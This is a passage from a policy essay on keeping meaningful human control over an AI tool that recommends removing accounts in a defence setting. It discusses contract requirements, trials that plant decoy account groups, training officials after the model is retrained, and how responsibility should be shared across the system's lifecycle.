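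A UK paper submitted to the Geneva talks in 2020 used a similar idea, calling the points where people can influence a weapon "touchpoints". Some researchers consider control over design stricter than control during use, because it does not assume that an operator who can intervene also understands what the system is doing. The stages also form a cycle, since a new model, a new kind of campaign or a change in the law can send the tool back to design and testing.

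Using the six dimensions of control, NATO researchers drafted requirements that a buyer could put in a contract. One requires the system to give a trained person "[sufficient time]" to understand the situation, decide and act. The buyer must replace the bracketed words with something measurable. This partly answers the complaint that meaningful human control is too vague for a rule, because the buyer must set a figure for each project even though the general standard stays open.

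For the takedown tool, the buyer could plant incorrect groups of accounts in a trial and require officials to reject at least 70% of them while working at the expected pace. The trial should include many planted groups, because with only ten, a team that normally catches half would still pass about one time in six. With 40, that team would pass less than one time in a hundred, while a team that catches 80% would pass about 96% of the time. The contract would also need to limit how many correct groups officials may reject, or a team could pass by rejecting everything. Directive 3000.09 requires weapons tests against "adaptive adversaries", and a similar duty here would mean letting some testers design decoys.

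Faster procurement leaves less time for such trials. Since April 2026 the British ministry has bought software and AI through a three-month fast-track process, whereas it previously took an average of 6.5 years to award contracts worth more than £20 million, according to CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era*. Speed matters because years-old software will miss current campaigns. The ministry could keep most of that benefit by signing the contract quickly and delaying live use until officials have passed the trial.

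Boardman and McNeish want organisations to reassess control whenever they connect systems, because people can lose control of the combined system even if they control each part. Suppose an ally's software labels an account as suspicious, a national database stores the label, and the takedown tool then counts it as evidence. Each system may work as intended, but the official sees what looks like independent confirmation. Boardman and McNeish also want ways for staff to report mistakes and loss of control, so that others learn about problems one official notices.

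A NATO research group regards meaningful human control as part of a complex system of people, organisations and technology that needs attention throughout an AI system's life, according to GovConExec's *NATO Report Examines Meaningful Human Control in Military AI Systems*. The group's report, which the alliance's Science and Technology Organization released on 14 January 2026, presents 17 possible methods, including design guidelines, measures of situational awareness and organisational training. Its "holistic bowtie model" shows how such methods interact at different levels, from one person and a machine to organisations and whole societies.

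The wider levels matter for the takedown tool because an official with enough time and a good screen still has little control if superiors treat every rejected recommendation as a failure to protect the country. But the report only weakly supports any particular safeguard. Nordic Defence Sector notes that the group found no universal solution and hopes that its methods will lead to further research. Boardman and McNeish drew on the draft report of a NATO group, probably the same one, so their agreement with the report is not independent confirmation.

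### Training with a machine that changes

Training has to prepare the official for the tool's failures as well as its normal operation. JSP 936 calls for practice on unusual cases that strain the human-machine team and force it back to other ways of working. An exercise for the takedown tool could include a genuine protest that looks coordinated, a batch of decoys, and an afternoon without the software to test whether staff can still do the job themselves.

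RAND's *One Team, One Fight* (2025), a study for the US Army on integrating soldiers and AI, explains why a short course is unlikely to be enough. Soldiers in the best small units can recognise each other in the dark by their outline and walk, and the best staffs gradually learn their commander's style and needs. According to the study, integrating people with machines will probably draw on civilian experience, but that experience is likely to need substantial adaptation to military settings.

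An official may need months to learn that the tool tends to flag emigrant communities. Unlike a human teammate, the tool can change overnight when the supplier updates the model. The official's experience may then be out of date, and could do harm if the new version makes different mistakes. JSP 936 requires the ministry to involve users in testing after it retrains a system. A ministry could go further and make officials practise on the new version before they approve live requests again. This would take some working days but would reveal any new pattern of errors.

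### Blame without power

Critics object that oversight duties can leave the official using the tool worse off. If a rule requires that official to understand the tool, resist automation bias and override mistakes, an inquiry can blame them for every mistake that gets through, even though the rule does not itself provide the time or evidence to do these things. The researcher M. C. Elish called a person in this position a "moral crumple zone".

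A Pentagon official told NOTUS that "the human operator and the chain of command", not the software, must answer for whether the forces use AI lawfully. The official is right that software cannot answer for anything, but the statement leaves out the supplier and puts the operator first, even though the operator may have the least power.

Lifecycle duties answer much of the objection because they apply to people who have power. Suppose the tool leads to the removal of 150 residents' accounts, and the official had six seconds to review each one. If the rule covered only the moment of approval, an inquiry would ask why the official approved the list. Under lifecycle duties, it would also ask who accepted a contract without a minimum review time, who skipped the trial with planted mistakes, and who kept the tool running when half the staff were ill. The official would still be responsible for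 ignoring a clear warning on the screen, but not for a workload that someone else set.

This answer works only if the duties are compulsory and leave records. A manager can ignore a recommendation to provide a second source of evidence without breaking a rule, while the official remains responsible for the approval. The official also needs a protected right to refuse. If the time for each decision falls below the figure in the contract, the official should be able to stop sending requests and report the reason without being penalised. This right would occasionally delay action against a real campaign, and some officials might use it too readily. A ministry could limit both problems by letting a named superior overrule a refusal in writing and take responsibility for the result.

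Spreading duties across the lifecycle creates a risk that buyers, developers, testers and managers will blame one another, because each holds only a small part of the responsibility. The British duty to name someone ultimately accountable for every use reduces this risk, but JSP 936 does not specify that this person must be able to hire more staff, change the software or withdraw it. A ministry that gave the title to someone without those powers would shift blame from the operator to a more senior person who also lacked the means to fix the problem.
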